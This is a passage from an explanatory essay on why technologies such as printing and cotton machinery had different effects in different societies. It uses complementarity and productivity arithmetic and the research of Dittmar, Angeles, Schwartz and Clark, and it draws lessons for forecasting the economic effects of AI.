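# Why the same technology transformed some societies and not others, and what that means for AI forecasts

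## How one technology can have different effects

Around 1910, a weaver in a New England cotton mill tended eight plain looms, while one in an Indian mill tended fewer than two, the economic historian Gregory Clark found in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987). The looms were similar, and most countries imported their mill machinery from Britain.

Many inventions, including printing, factory motors, village electricity and computers, have had large effects in one society and small effects in another. Researchers give two main explanations. Some think that users got little out of a device because they lacked other things it needs, such as trained workers, roads or a suitable building. Others point to the laws and customs that determine who may use a device and who keeps the proceeds. The subject is topical again because forecasters can measure what an artificial intelligence (AI)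 system does in a test but have to guess what hospitals, ministries and farms will do with it.

### Access, intensity and yield

A society may gain less than its neighbour from a technology because it cannot get the technology (access), because its people have it but use it little (intensity), or because they use it as much as anyone and gain less each time (yield). The average gain per person is the product of the three:

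gain per person = share of people with access × use per person with access × gain per unit of use

Imagine two countries in which 80 per cent of workers have a new tool. In the first, those workers use it ten hours a week and gain $1 from each hour of use. In the second, they use it two hours a week and gain 50 cents from each hour. Averaged over all workers, the gain is $8 a week in the first country and 80 cents in the second, even though a survey of who has the tool would give the same result in both.

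*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) splits card transactions per head into two factors, the share of people who hold a card and the number of transactions per holder. Most older research on diffusion (the spread of a technology among its possible users) covers only the first factor, and it counts a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. Ignoring how much adopters use a technology matters less for the distant past, when a technology might reach one country centuries before another, but it hides a good deal of the difference between countries in the twentieth century. For example, Uruguay had long had power stations by 1990, but that year it produced only as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949.

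Figures on AI need the same care. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from the end of 2025 in which 50 per cent of American workers had used AI at work but only 13 per cent used it daily. Like that poll, two surveys of firms measured adoption rather than yield, and they disagree even about adoption. The US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 per cent in November 2025. Most of that gap is probably due to who answered, since McKinsey's respondents were disproportionately large corporations and the Census sample contains only a handful of them.

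Yield is the hardest of the three to measure, partly because it depends on whether one divides output by machines or by workers. Clark found that a Japanese loom produced nearly as much cloth per hour as an English one. The gap between the two industries was in output per worker.

### General-purpose technologies

Some technologies can vary more in their effects than others. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described "general purpose technologies", which are used in many sectors, keep improving, and make it easier for their users to invent things. Electricity is the standard example.

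The third mark matters most here. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved some energy, but gained more by redesigning the factory, because machines no longer had to stand where a drive shaft could reach them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this an innovational complementarity, meaning that progress in the motor makes inventive work by its users more valuable. Much of the benefit therefore depends on users working out, at their own expense, how to take advantage of the device, and some are much better placed to do so than others.

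Economists call that expense the cost of co-invention, and they have usually used it to explain why some firms adopt early and others late. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) think this explanation puts too much weight on the cost of adoption and too little on the benefit. Steam supplied power and the internet made communication easier, so a firm's decision to adopt also depends on whether it wants that particular benefit. This is a reason to be cautious about any argument that applies the history of electricity directly to AI.

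The term "general purpose technology" is loosely defined. Scholars have applied it to the waterwheel, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. Whether a technology qualifies also doesn't determine how large its effect will be. The shipping container probably doesn't qualify, because it has barely improved as a technology. Yet Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller estimated in 2016 that container shipping raised the value of trade among 22 rich countries by 1,240 per cent between 1967 and 1982. The business economist David Teece, who reports that estimate, puts containers in a lesser class of "enabling technologies". In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (2018),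 he put AI in that class too, as something that might one day become a general purpose technology.

Eight years later Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code, has all three marks. They cite its spread across industries, follow-on products such as coding agents, and the falling cost of running a model of given ability. They also think it may make research more efficient, which would prolong its effect on growth. If they are right, the benefits of generative AI will probably be uneven, at least for a while, because they will depend so much on what its users build around it.

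### Complementary assets and institutions

The phrase "complementary assets" comes from a 1986 paper by Teece on the narrower question of who profits from an invention. His revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the medical scanner that the British company EMI brought to the United States in 1973. Teece calls the scanner the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

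Teece's general explanation is that an invention earns money only in combination with other things, such as competitive manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. Where rivals can copy the invention easily, profit goes to whoever controls those other things. How hard they are to obtain depends on their type:

- Generic assets serve many purposes. A maker of running shoes can use mostly ordinary factory equipment.
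- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction only: either the invention needs the asset or the asset needs the invention.
- Cospecialised assets and the invention need each other. Container ships are of little use without container terminals, and the terminals are of little use without the ships.

Generic assets can usually be bought. Cospecialised assets, such as a port and the ships that use it, are harder to obtain because they depend on each other, and nobody wants to build one before the other exists.

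Teece wrote from the seller's side and assumed that the invention was worth selling. He later admitted that the 1986 paper had ["ducked"] the question of why so many inventions never reach the market, and in 2018 he extended the framework to general-purpose and enabling technologies. Economists who study productivity apply the idea to buyers, and count as a complementary asset anything else a user needs in order to benefit from a technology, such as a skill, a new factory layout, a road or a competent manager. Complementary assets determined how the gain was divided in EMI's case, but in this broader sense they also determine whether a factory owner gains anything from a new motor.

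Institutions are the laws, political arrangements and settled practices that determine who may use a technology and who gains from it. They can affect access to a technology. Britain, for example, banned the export of most textile machinery until 1842, though with limited success, since according to Clark there were spinning mills in France, Prussia and the United States before 1800. Institutions can also affect how intensively a technology is used. According to David and Wright, American factories adopted electric power faster once utilities were largely free of regulation by town governments, because investors could then finance large regional networks and the price of power fell.

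That second case shows that institutions and assets can overlap, because the network was an asset that a political change made possible. The practical difference is who can supply what is missing. A firm can train its staff or knock down a wall, but it can rarely rewrite the law on its own.

### The arithmetic of complementarity

Economists describe what a technology "needs" more precisely as its complements. Two things are complements when having one raises the gain from adding the other. The idea goes back to Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave it its modern form around 1990.

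Take an invented firm that can buy a machine, reorganise its workshop, do both or do neither. Its weekly output in each case is:

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100 | 98 |
| Machine | 102 | 125 |

Write f(m, r) for output, where m is 1 if the firm has the machine and r is 1 if it has reorganised. The machine and the reorganisation are complements if

f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0)

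The left side is what the machine adds in a reorganised firm (125 − 98 = 27). The right side is what it adds in an unreorganised one (102 − 100 = 2). The machine's value therefore depends on whether the firm that buys it has reorganised.

An equivalent condition is that the effect of making both changes is at least the sum of the effects of making each alone. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) applies this form to firms that introduce new products, new processes or both. In the example, the two changes together add 25, while separately they add 2 and −2, for a sum of zero.

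Now suppose the machine costs the equivalent of 10 units of output a week. A firm that only buys the machine ends up with 92, and a firm that only reorganises has 98. Both are worse off than a firm that does nothing, while a firm that makes both changes has 115. A careful manager who tries one change at a time will reject each of them, on good evidence. Complements can therefore lead some sensible firms, or whole countries, to make both changes while others make neither, and the difference can last a long time. For the same reason, a pilot project that tests the machine in an unreorganised workshop would measure its value there accurately but badly underestimate its value in a reorganised one.

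*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009) reviews 73 empirical studies of organisations. Studies that tested two or three factors at a time gave mixed results, especially for management practices. Nearly all the studies that compared whole systems of practices found that firms with the full set did better. Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity is more a property of whole systems than of pairs of factors, and that when a test of a pair finds no complementarity, the researchers may have overlooked a third factor.

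That may be true, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. The theory does not specify in advance which things are complements, so researchers mostly infer them from their effects, and anyone can explain a disappointing result by naming a missing complement. The explanation is more convincing when researchers name the complement before testing for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) sets out a standard way to do this, using two tests. The first is whether firms with more AI capability tend to be in fields that are readier for AI, as one would expect if managers knew that the two go together. The second is whether having both raises a firm's productivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. The second test compares each firm with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms, but it cannot rule out that productivity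 rose because of some other change that arrived along with the AI, such as a better chief executive.

### Measuring productivity

Much of the evidence on these cases comes as one of two ratios. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs of labour and capital together. A common way to calculate it is

A = Y / (K^a × L^(1−a))

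where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight given to capital, often about one third.

Labour productivity and total factor productivity can move in opposite directions. Suppose the machine in the example adds 30 per cent to the firm's capital and the number of workers stays the same. The extra capital alone should raise output by about 9 per cent. In the firm that bought the machine and changed nothing else, labour productivity rises by 2 per cent but total factor productivity falls by more than 6 per cent, because the owner bought a lot of equipment and got little from it. In the firm that also reorganised, labour productivity rises by 25 per cent and total factor productivity by about 14 per cent. Total factor productivity can therefore be poor during a period of heavy spending on a new technology, even a good one.

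Total factor productivity is the growth that remains after economists account for the inputs they can measure. It can rise because of a better factory layout, more skilled workers (unless the statistics adjust for skill) or errors in the data. A jump means that something other than the quantity of labour and capital changed, but economists need other evidence to find out what.

### What makes a comparison fair

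Attributing a difference in results to the setting requires comparing the same technology in different settings and having some reason to think the setting caused the difference.

The first requirement is hard to meet even in cotton, a highly standardised industry. By 1910, only North American mills made wide use of automatic looms. Mills in different countries also wove different qualities of cloth and employed different proportions of women and children. Clark compared staffing on particular machines and still found the pattern. Technologies that keep improving create a further problem, because countries that adopt them at different times get very different machines under the same name. Baily and colleagues note that a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs, delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) in 2007, and that a $299 one delivered 15.1 in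 2024.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Better-paid workers in the cotton mills minded more looms, but Clark concedes that this alone does not show which led to which. High wages might push owners to economise on labour, or efficient workers might command high wages. An experiment, or a sudden change in the law that affects only some users, can sometimes help settle the question. Most of the historical cases have neither, so the best available method is to check whether each rival explanation is large enough to account for the difference. Clark calculated that cheap labour replacing machinery could explain at most about 15 per cent of the extra workers per machine in Chinese mills, even on assumptions that favoured this explanation.

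## Printing in Europe, East Asia and the Ottoman Empire

Printers in China were carving texts into wooden blocks centuries before Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. The Chinese had also invented paper and movable type, which consists of separate characters that a printer can rearrange for each new page. Korean craftsmen cast metal type long before Gutenberg did. But the steep rise in book production came in Europe. The Ottoman Empire had been quick to adopt gunpowder, but no Muslim printer there published a book until 1729.

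Historians have attributed printing's different effects in these regions to scripts, rulers or readers. Hippe (2015), in *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*, asks why Korea, which had metal type and later an alphabet, saw no economic breakthrough. Asking this presumes that the press did a great deal for Europe, which is harder to establish than is commonly thought.

### European cities with and without a press

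Between 1450 and 1500 the real price of books in Europe fell by about two-thirds, but economists found no effect of printing in figures for productivity or income per head. The historian Gregory Clark called its effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small", partly because the book trade was small. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked instead for benefits to people outside the trade. He studied cities because printers worked there and most of their customers lived there.

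He found that printers had set up presses in 205 of 1,811 European cities by 1500, and compared the later population growth of those cities with that of the others. He used population as a rough measure of prosperity because wage records survive for only a few places. Deaths outnumbered births in the towns of the time, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants, most of whom went where trade was good.

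Dittmar concludes that cities with presses grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them, but his individual estimates vary widely with the method and sample. The table converts these estimates to show how much larger a city with a press was by 1600 than a city without one that started at the same size.

| Comparison | Extra size by 1600 |
|---|---|
| Simple average, weighted by population | 22% |
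| 495 cities, adjusted for size, location, universities and so on | 21% |
| 202 cities with population figures for every century from 1300 to 1800 | 40% |
| Ports among those 202 | about 300% |
| Inland cities among those 202 | 11%, not statistically significant |
| Estimate based on distance from Mainz | 78% |

The cities that were about to get presses had no significant lead over other cities in the century before 1500. This counts against the idea that presses simply went to cities that were already more dynamic.

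The difference between ports and inland cities matters most for understanding why a technology benefits only some places. Dittmar detected little effect from presses in inland cities, but a port with a press ended the century about four times as large, relative to its starting size, as a port without one. That figure is rough because only 16 ports in the sample had presses. Dittmar suggests ports may have gained more because printing spread commercial skills. From the 1480s printers sold hundreds of "commercial arithmetics", textbooks that taught young men to work out exchange rates, interest and shares of profit. The first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. These skills were most valuable to merchants in long-distance trade, who needed access to water before there were railways.

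In the terms of the earlier workshop example, the harbour was a complement to the press. By 1500, 36 per cent of the ports in the sample had a press, compared with 43 per cent of the inland cities. If printers had been choosing cities that they expected to grow, they would presumably have chosen more ports.

The effect also varied by country, at least in simple averages. Spanish cities with presses outgrew other Spanish cities by about two-thirds between 1500 and 1600. In Italy and Germany the difference was under 5 per cent, and Dutch cities with presses grew more slowly than those without. Dittmar attributes the poor Dutch and later German results largely to religious wars, which he links to printing because pamphlets had helped to spread the quarrels behind them. Printing may therefore have helped to ruin some of the cities that adopted it. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), the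 output of German presses fell by roughly 80 per cent.

Dittmar adds up these gains for Europe as a whole and estimates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of all city growth in the sixteenth century. This assumes that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of cities without them. He offers evidence for the assumption, but it is a strong one because migration drove city growth, and a young man who moved to Antwerp because of its presses may have left another town smaller.

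### Distance from Mainz

Printers chose where to settle, and they may have chosen towns that already had advantages. Boerner's *A time to print, a time to reform* reports that towns with public clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to go on to adopt the press, which suggests that presses went to places already familiar with machinery. A comparison of cities with and without presses could therefore be measuring the effect of skilled metalworkers or curious town councillors rather than the press itself.

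To get round this, Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, which is a variable that must influence whether the city got a press but have no other influence on its growth.

In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast type, which required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to dismantle a press and destroy the evidence of their work. The first known published instructions appeared in 1540. The printers who carried the craft across Europe were nearly all Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. One historian, whom Dittmar quotes, described many early printers as "nomads, trusting to luck". Equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so a printer needed a backer, and once he found one he had little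 reason to travel farther.

The calculation has two steps. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by 1500 by about 4 percentage points. It also lowered the city's growth over the next century by about 2 per cent. If distance affected growth only by way of presses, the effect of a press is the second figure divided by the first. In the regression's own units, which are logarithms, this is

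effect of a press = −0.03 / −0.06 = 0.5

With unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58, equivalent to 78 per cent more growth, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 per cent to more than 200 per cent.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts that the method works at all. One of her objections is that it is not obvious why a town's distance from Mainz should still have mattered in 1500. By 1480, printers were working in more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries, so a town far from Mainz could find a printer much closer to home.

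Zhao's other objection is statistical. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost any point on a map will be correlated with almost anything that varies across the map. She simulated an outcome determined by one randomly placed centre, and found that distance from a different random point was significant at the 1 per cent level in 92 per cent of 100,000 trials. When the outcome had spread from 50 centres, distance from a single irrelevant point was still significant 60 per cent of the time.

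Zhao also tried it on real data, about Protestantism rather than printing. Other economists had used distance from Wittenberg, where Martin Luther taught, to predict which German cities became Protestant. She replaced Wittenberg with each of 25 other places, and distance from 24 of them also predicted Protestantism. One of the 24 was Rome, which is very unlikely to have been a source of Protestantism.

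Dittmar had anticipated some of this. He reran his calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and only Mainz gave a significant result. This gives his choice of Mainz limited support, because the Mainz result is only just significant, and the estimates for London and Wittenberg were larger but noisier. His check on the period before printing is also weaker than it looks. Distance from Mainz had no significant relation to growth between 1400 and 1500, but the estimate for that century, −0.05, is larger than the −0.03 for the century after, and is insignificant only because it is less precise. (In an earlier version of the paper, which compared cities within countries, the estimate had the opposite sign.) Finally, Zhao cites recent work that raises the threshold for how strongly an instrument must predict adoption from an F-statistic of 10 to one of 100,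 and the F-statistic for distance from Mainz is about 21.

The 78 per cent estimate is therefore best set aside. The simpler evidence is more reliable, because cities with presses had no clear lead before 1500 but a substantial one afterwards, mostly in ports. An effect of 20 to 40 per cent over a century seems plausible, which would still be large for one industry.

### Prices and competing printers

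A city with one printer and a city with five both count as adopters in that comparison. Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied the difference in *New media and competition*. In many cities, one printer had a monopoly. They report in a summary for the LSE that book prices fell by 25 per cent when one more firm entered a city's market.

Book prices fell everywhere by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or about 91 per cent over 100 years. Adjusted for changes in content, format and illustration, they fell by 1.7 per cent a year, or about 82 per cent over 100 years. Most of the decline was therefore a fall in the price of comparable books, and the rest came from printers making plainer ones.

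Competition also affected what printers published. Printers who could not profitably undercut their rivals tried to sell different books. Protestant ideas spread further in German cities where several printers were competing just before Luther began his campaign in 1517. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and poor relief. Where competition in business textbooks increased, printers published more of these books, and historical records show more people from those places with notable careers in commerce and the professions.

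Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because a lively city might attract both printers and Protestants. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers, which change the number of competitors in a city for reasons that have little to do with its readers. The results pointed the same way. A printer's death looks like a better instrument than distance, since it can affect one city without affecting its neighbour.

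Before printing, the median professor in Italy earned about as much as a skilled worker. Professors' pay rose sharply once presses arrived, most of all for teachers of scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. Dittmar later found that scientific activity grew particularly where printing coincided with universities and political competition. Universities had given science limited support before printing, so neither universities nor presses seem to have been enough on their own.

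Dittmar argues that the effects of printing were local partly because books were hard to transport. They were heavy, fragile and sensitive to damp, and carrying them about 360 kilometres raised their price by 20 per cent, so printers often reprinted a text instead of shipping it. Pamphlets and price lists travelled even less. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together in person.

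Zhao takes a different view in her more recent research on the book market between 1450 and 1550. She finds that printers specialised in different titles and traded them widely. In her account, printing's main contribution was shorter and simpler books that nobody would have thought worth copying by hand, aimed at poorer, less educated readers. If she is right, the benefits spread well beyond the cities with presses, so comparisons between cities understate what printing did for Europe and overstate what a city gained by having its own press. Either way, the benefits of European printing came through a large number of ordinary customers, which raises the question of whether printers elsewhere had such a market.

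### Blocks and type in China

Chinese printers knew about movable type but mostly kept carving woodblocks. *The great divergence and the economics of printing* (Angeles, 2016) argues that this was the rational choice for a commercial printer whose customers read Chinese.

The reasoning starts from when the printer has to pay. To print from blocks, he needs little equipment at first, but he pays for a carver to cut every new page in reverse on a piece of wood. To print from type, he first buys a font, a full set of characters with enough copies of the common ones. Setting a page is then cheaper than carving it, and he can take the page apart afterwards and reuse the type, so he recovers the cost of the font over many pages.

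How much a printer must invest in type depends on the writing system. A European font needs perhaps a hundred characters, counting capitals, punctuation and joined letters. A Chinese font needs thousands, many of which the printer will seldom use. Setting a page is also slower, because the typesetter has to find each character among those thousands.

Another advantage of carved blocks is that a printer can keep them for years and print fifty more copies whenever someone wants them. With type, he must either set the whole book again or print a large stock at the start, which ties up money in paper for copies that may not sell.

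Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Costs are in coins and leave out paper, ink and presswork, which are assumed to cost the same for every method.

| | European type | Chinese type | Carved blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font, paid once | 1,200 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Each page, first printing | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Each page, every reprint | 4 | 7 | 0 |

The number of pages at which type becomes cheaper than blocks is

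break-even pages = cost of font / (carving cost per page − setting cost per page)

The European printer breaks even after 1,200 / (10 − 4) = 200 pages, less than one ordinary book. The Chinese printer breaks even after 30,000 / (10 − 7) = 10,000 pages, or 40 books of 250 pages. A small family firm might never print that many, and a lender would have to wait years to be repaid.

That calculation assumes that the firm prints each book once. If it reprints every book once, setting type costs 14 coins a page in total and carving still costs 10, so the Chinese printer should choose carving even if the font is free.

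By the same arithmetic, movable type would make sense in China for a customer who could afford a font and wanted a great many pages in few copies, with no reprints. Angeles reports that his simulations predict movable type in specific circumstances that closely match the historical record. Two well-known uses of Chinese type fit this pattern. In the 1720s the imperial court used copper type to print only about 65 sets of an encyclopaedia of about 10,000 chapters. Printers also set family genealogies in wooden type, since a clan needed only a few copies and would want a new version a generation later.

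By Angeles's analysis, block printing did not make printing more costly in China, so the Chinese script did not hold back learning by keeping books expensive, and printing costs can't explain why China produced fewer books than Europe. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a European and a Chinese firm each publish 40 books of 250 pages and print each book three times. The European firm spends 1,200 on its font and 120,000 on setting pages, while the Chinese firm spends only 100,000, on carving blocks that it reuses. If each book were printed only once, the European firm would spend less than half as much as the Chinese one. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often Chinese firms reused their blocks.

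If cost was not the obstacle, China's lower output must have another explanation. According to medieval.eu's *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840*, the legal scholar Ting Xu concludes that centralised censorship probably slowed the growth of skills and knowledge in China. This is plausible but uncertain, because a count of books is not evidence of why China produced fewer. The counts may also favour Europe, because a Chinese publisher could go on printing from old blocks for decades without creating a new edition for historians to find.

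Printing also had effects in China. The political scientist Stasavage groups together three developments of the Song dynasty (960–1279): centres of woodblock printing, county schools with government support, and greater social mobility through the imperial examinations. He measures mobility by the number of men in each prefecture who were the first in their family to reach the highest examination rank. If the three did go together, printing helped to change who entered the Chinese elite. Lin (2013), reviewing research on Chinese books, warns against broad generalisations. The technology and economics of printing were very different in China and Europe, but in both places readers were enthusiastic about printed books for education and critics worried about corrupted texts.

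In China, candidates for those examinations studied a fixed body of classical texts, so demand for the same books continued from one generation to the next, which was ideal for block printing. A European printer with a cheap font had more to gain from new works, such as a pamphlet or this year's merchants' manual, and according to Dittmar and Seabold, it was the content of books that was associated with city growth and religious change. The script may therefore have mattered after all, by affecting which kinds of books printers had reason to produce rather than the price of books, but none of these studies tests that possibility.

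### Korea's metal type and alphabet

Korea is the obvious place to test an explanation based on writing systems. Its printers used metal type before Gutenberg, and in the 1440s King Sejong's court created an alphabet, now called Hangul, that ordinary people could learn quickly. Korean printing did not expand rapidly soon afterwards, which suggests that the number of characters was not the main obstacle in East Asia. Hippe therefore finds Korea more interesting than China, and is surprised that Western economists have paid it so little attention.

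The test is imperfect, however, because the Korean alphabet, Hangul, didn't save printers money the way European alphabets did. Koreans mostly didn't print books in it. Officials and scholars went on writing in classical Chinese for centuries, and some of them opposed the alphabet from the start. Most Korean metal type was therefore Chinese type, which was expensive. Hangul is also awkward to set because its letters are grouped into square syllables, and a printer who casts each syllable as one piece needs well over a thousand pieces.

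Hippe suggests that a shortage of natural resources for an existing technology can prompt people to invent a new one, and he uses Korean metal type as an example. Court funding also seems to help explain why Koreans used metal type. The Korean court paid for most of the large fonts and used them to print many different works in small editions for officials and scholars. Type is better than blocks for this kind of printing, even with thousands of characters. The court could afford an up-front cost that would have ruined a private firm, and it didn't need to recover the money from readers.

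Korea's choice of technology therefore supports the cost argument, while its later history shows that an alphabet and metal type were not enough to create a mass market for books. Unlike Venice or Augsburg, Korea lacked many private printers competing to sell books to merchants and artisans. In Europe, one additional competitor cut prices by a quarter. Korea's royal printing office had no competitors and no reason to look for readers outside the elite. Korea had access to metal type before Europe did, but its intensity of use was much lower.

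It is still unclear whether private printers were missing because the court discouraged them or because too few people would have bought their books. Hippe leans towards the influence of governments, which he thinks had a major effect on printing in both East and West. But a court that prints for its own officials doesn't necessarily stop others from printing, and low demand would also explain the lack of private printers. The same uncertainty applies to the Ottoman case, where the argument for government obstruction is more fully developed.

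### Ottoman rulers and printed books

Jewish refugees from Spain printed a Hebrew book in Istanbul in 1493, less than half a century after Gutenberg's first press. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. Muslims had to wait until 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III authorised İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, to print in Ottoman Turkish, which was then written in Arabic script. Müteferrika's first book appeared two years later. Since the empire already had presses, the puzzle is why its Muslim majority made so little use of printing when their neighbours were already using it.

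The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin proposed an answer in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012). In their model, a ruler tries to maximize revenue after collection costs. These costs are lower when people regard the ruler as legitimate, because they pay without much coercion. Rulers get legitimacy from groups the public respects, the most important of which in the Ottoman Empire were the Muslim religious authorities. Their standing depended partly on their control over learning. Cheap books would have weakened that control and made their support less valuable to the sultan.

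Whether a ruler allows a technology then depends on how it affects tax revenue. The technology raises output, which brings in more tax, but it may also make tax harder to collect. The ruler blocks it if the second effect is larger.

In an invented example, a ruler raises 100 in tax and spends 20 collecting it, which leaves him 80. Printing would raise the tax to 102, but it would also weaken the clerics who tell people to obey him, and collection would then cost 30. That would leave him 72, so he bans the press, even though his subjects would be richer with it. If a parliament also supports his right to rule, losing some clerical support raises the cost of collection only to 21. Printing then leaves him 81, so he allows it.

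The model explains why the sultans adopted gunpowder quickly, since cannons did nothing to undermine the clergy. It also explains why they could tolerate Hebrew and Armenian presses, whose books posed no threat to Muslim religious authority, and why the 1727 permission to print excluded religious works, which clerics had most reason to worry about. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin add that by 1727 the sultans had found other sources of legitimacy.

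They argue that European kings had stopped relying on the Church for legitimacy more than a century before Gutenberg, so kings had little reason to protect it from the press, and the Pope alone could not have stopped printing. Events in Europe broadly fit this. According to Dittmar, printing fell outside the existing guild rules, and neither scribes, princes nor the Church resisted it at first. Hippe describes how printing later made it harder for the Church to suppress criticism. In the 1410s Church authorities burned both the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus and his writings. When Luther made similar criticisms a century later, his pamphlets were circulating in thousands of copies, too many to burn them all.

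Hippe's account also raises a difficulty for the model, which assumes that a ruler can foresee what a technology will do to his supporters. The Church was Gutenberg's first customer and saw the press as a good way to spread the faith. It issued some orders against heretical printing from 1479, but took more than 70 years to adapt its censorship properly. According to the traditional story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, both before Luther showed what printed pamphlets could do to a religious hierarchy. If the sultans acted for the reason the model gives, they saw the danger sooner and more clearly than the popes did.

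Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz found no solid evidence for either of the two bans attributed to them, and no text of the orders is known to survive. She traces the story to the French writer André Thevet, who published it in 1584, about a century after the first supposed ban. Later European authors repeated it. A surviving order from 1588 is evidence against a ban, because in it Sultan Murad III protected European merchants who were importing books into the empire, including printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish.

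Schwartz also objects that asking what stopped the Ottomans from printing assumes any society would adopt the press unless somebody prevented it. Ottoman readers already had a working system of handwritten books. Scribes could produce single copies to order, so nobody had to risk money on unsold stock. Readers valued fine handwriting, and students often learned a text by copying it out under a teacher. In a society where few people could read, printing may have met a need that not many customers had.

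The cost of type was another obstacle to Ottoman printing. Most Arabic letters change shape according to their position in a word, and many combine with their neighbours, so a good font needs several hundred different pieces. That is far fewer than in Chinese but several times as many as in Latin script. An Ottoman printer would have had to sell more pages than a European one to recover his investment, in a market that was probably smaller.

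Müteferrika's career comes closest to testing whether a ban had been holding back strong demand for printing. If it had, printing should have expanded after the sultan permitted it in 1727. Müteferrika printed 17 titles before he died in the 1740s, mostly in editions of 500 to 1,000 copies, and his press then stood largely idle for decades. This is evidence against a large unmet demand for dictionaries, histories and works of geography, which he mainly published. But the sultan had licensed only one press and had ruled out the religious books that would probably have sold best, so the episode is a poor guide to demand for printing as a whole, and especially for religious books.

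The evidence supports a more modest institutional explanation than the story of the two bans. Müteferrika sought the sultan's permission and a favourable ruling from the chief religious authority, which suggests that he thought it unsafe or impossible to go ahead without them. The terms he received limited what he could print. Presses were also vulnerable to attack. Soldiers raided the Greek press in Istanbul within months of its opening, although the raid was triggered by a quarrel among Christians rather than hostility to printing. A printer deciding whether to spend several years' income on type would have taken such risks into account. A printer in Germany could set up without asking anybody, and if one town turned against him, he could move to another under a different prince.

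None of this establishes that the sultans blocked printing to protect their legitimacy. The model could be right about their motives even if they never issued a ban, because a printer who expects a refusal does not apply. But the archives would then look the same as if nobody had wanted to print. Petitions from would-be Muslim printers before 1727, with the court's replies, would help separate the two explanations. Until historians find some, the limits on Müteferrika's licence are better evidence for the institutional account than the decrees of 1485 and 1515.

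## The same cotton machines in New England, Britain and Asia

Cotton mills make a fairer comparison than printing, where Chinese and German printers never had quite the same technology because the Chinese needed a far larger font. Outside North America, most cotton mill machines came from Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry, and many owners hired British mechanics to install them. The first Indian mills copied British designs, including the stones under the machines.

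*Technology in the Great Divergence* (Clark and Feenstra, 2003) reports that machine makers such as Platt sold foreign buyers a package that included technical advice, help with construction, and managers and skilled workers to train the local staff. They also supplied machines on trial. In a sample of nine years between 1890 and 1914, Platt took 110 orders from England for ring frames, a type of spinning machine, and 66 each from India and Japan. Distance was a small obstacle by then. In 1906 it cost 8 shillings to send a ton of cotton goods 30 miles by rail from Manchester to Liverpool, and only 30 shillings to ship it from Liverpool to Bombay. A mill owner in India who had trouble with a machine in the 1840s waited at least ten months for the maker's reply, but from 1865 he could send a telegram that arrived within 24 hours.

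Mill owners in all these countries therefore had much the same access to the technology, but they staffed it very differently. Clark calculated that in 1910 one New England mill worker tended as much machinery as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers, or nearly 6 workers in India, Japan or China. He counted a loom as 1 and a ring spindle as 0.011, roughly in proportion to the labour each needed in Britain, and divided the total by the number of workers on a shift. The measure is crude, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the gap in output per worker, since mills in low-wage countries generally got no more out of each machine per hour than British mills did, and often less.

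### Why cheap labour did not win the market

An Indian mill worker earned $0.78 for a 55-hour week and an English one $5.00. Other things cost more in India. A mill was 38 per cent dearer to build and equip, and coal cost twice as much. But wages were the largest part of the expense of turning raw cotton into cloth. In England they made up 61.8 per cent of it, while interest on capital made up 22.4 per cent, wear and supplies 12.4 per cent, and coal 3.4 per cent. If an Indian mill had used labour, machines and coal in the same proportions as an English one, its costs relative to England's would have been

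0.618 × (0.78 / 5.00) + 0.224 × (18.70 / 15.06) + 0.124 × (17.56 / 12.72) + 0.034 × (5.02 / 2.50) = 0.61

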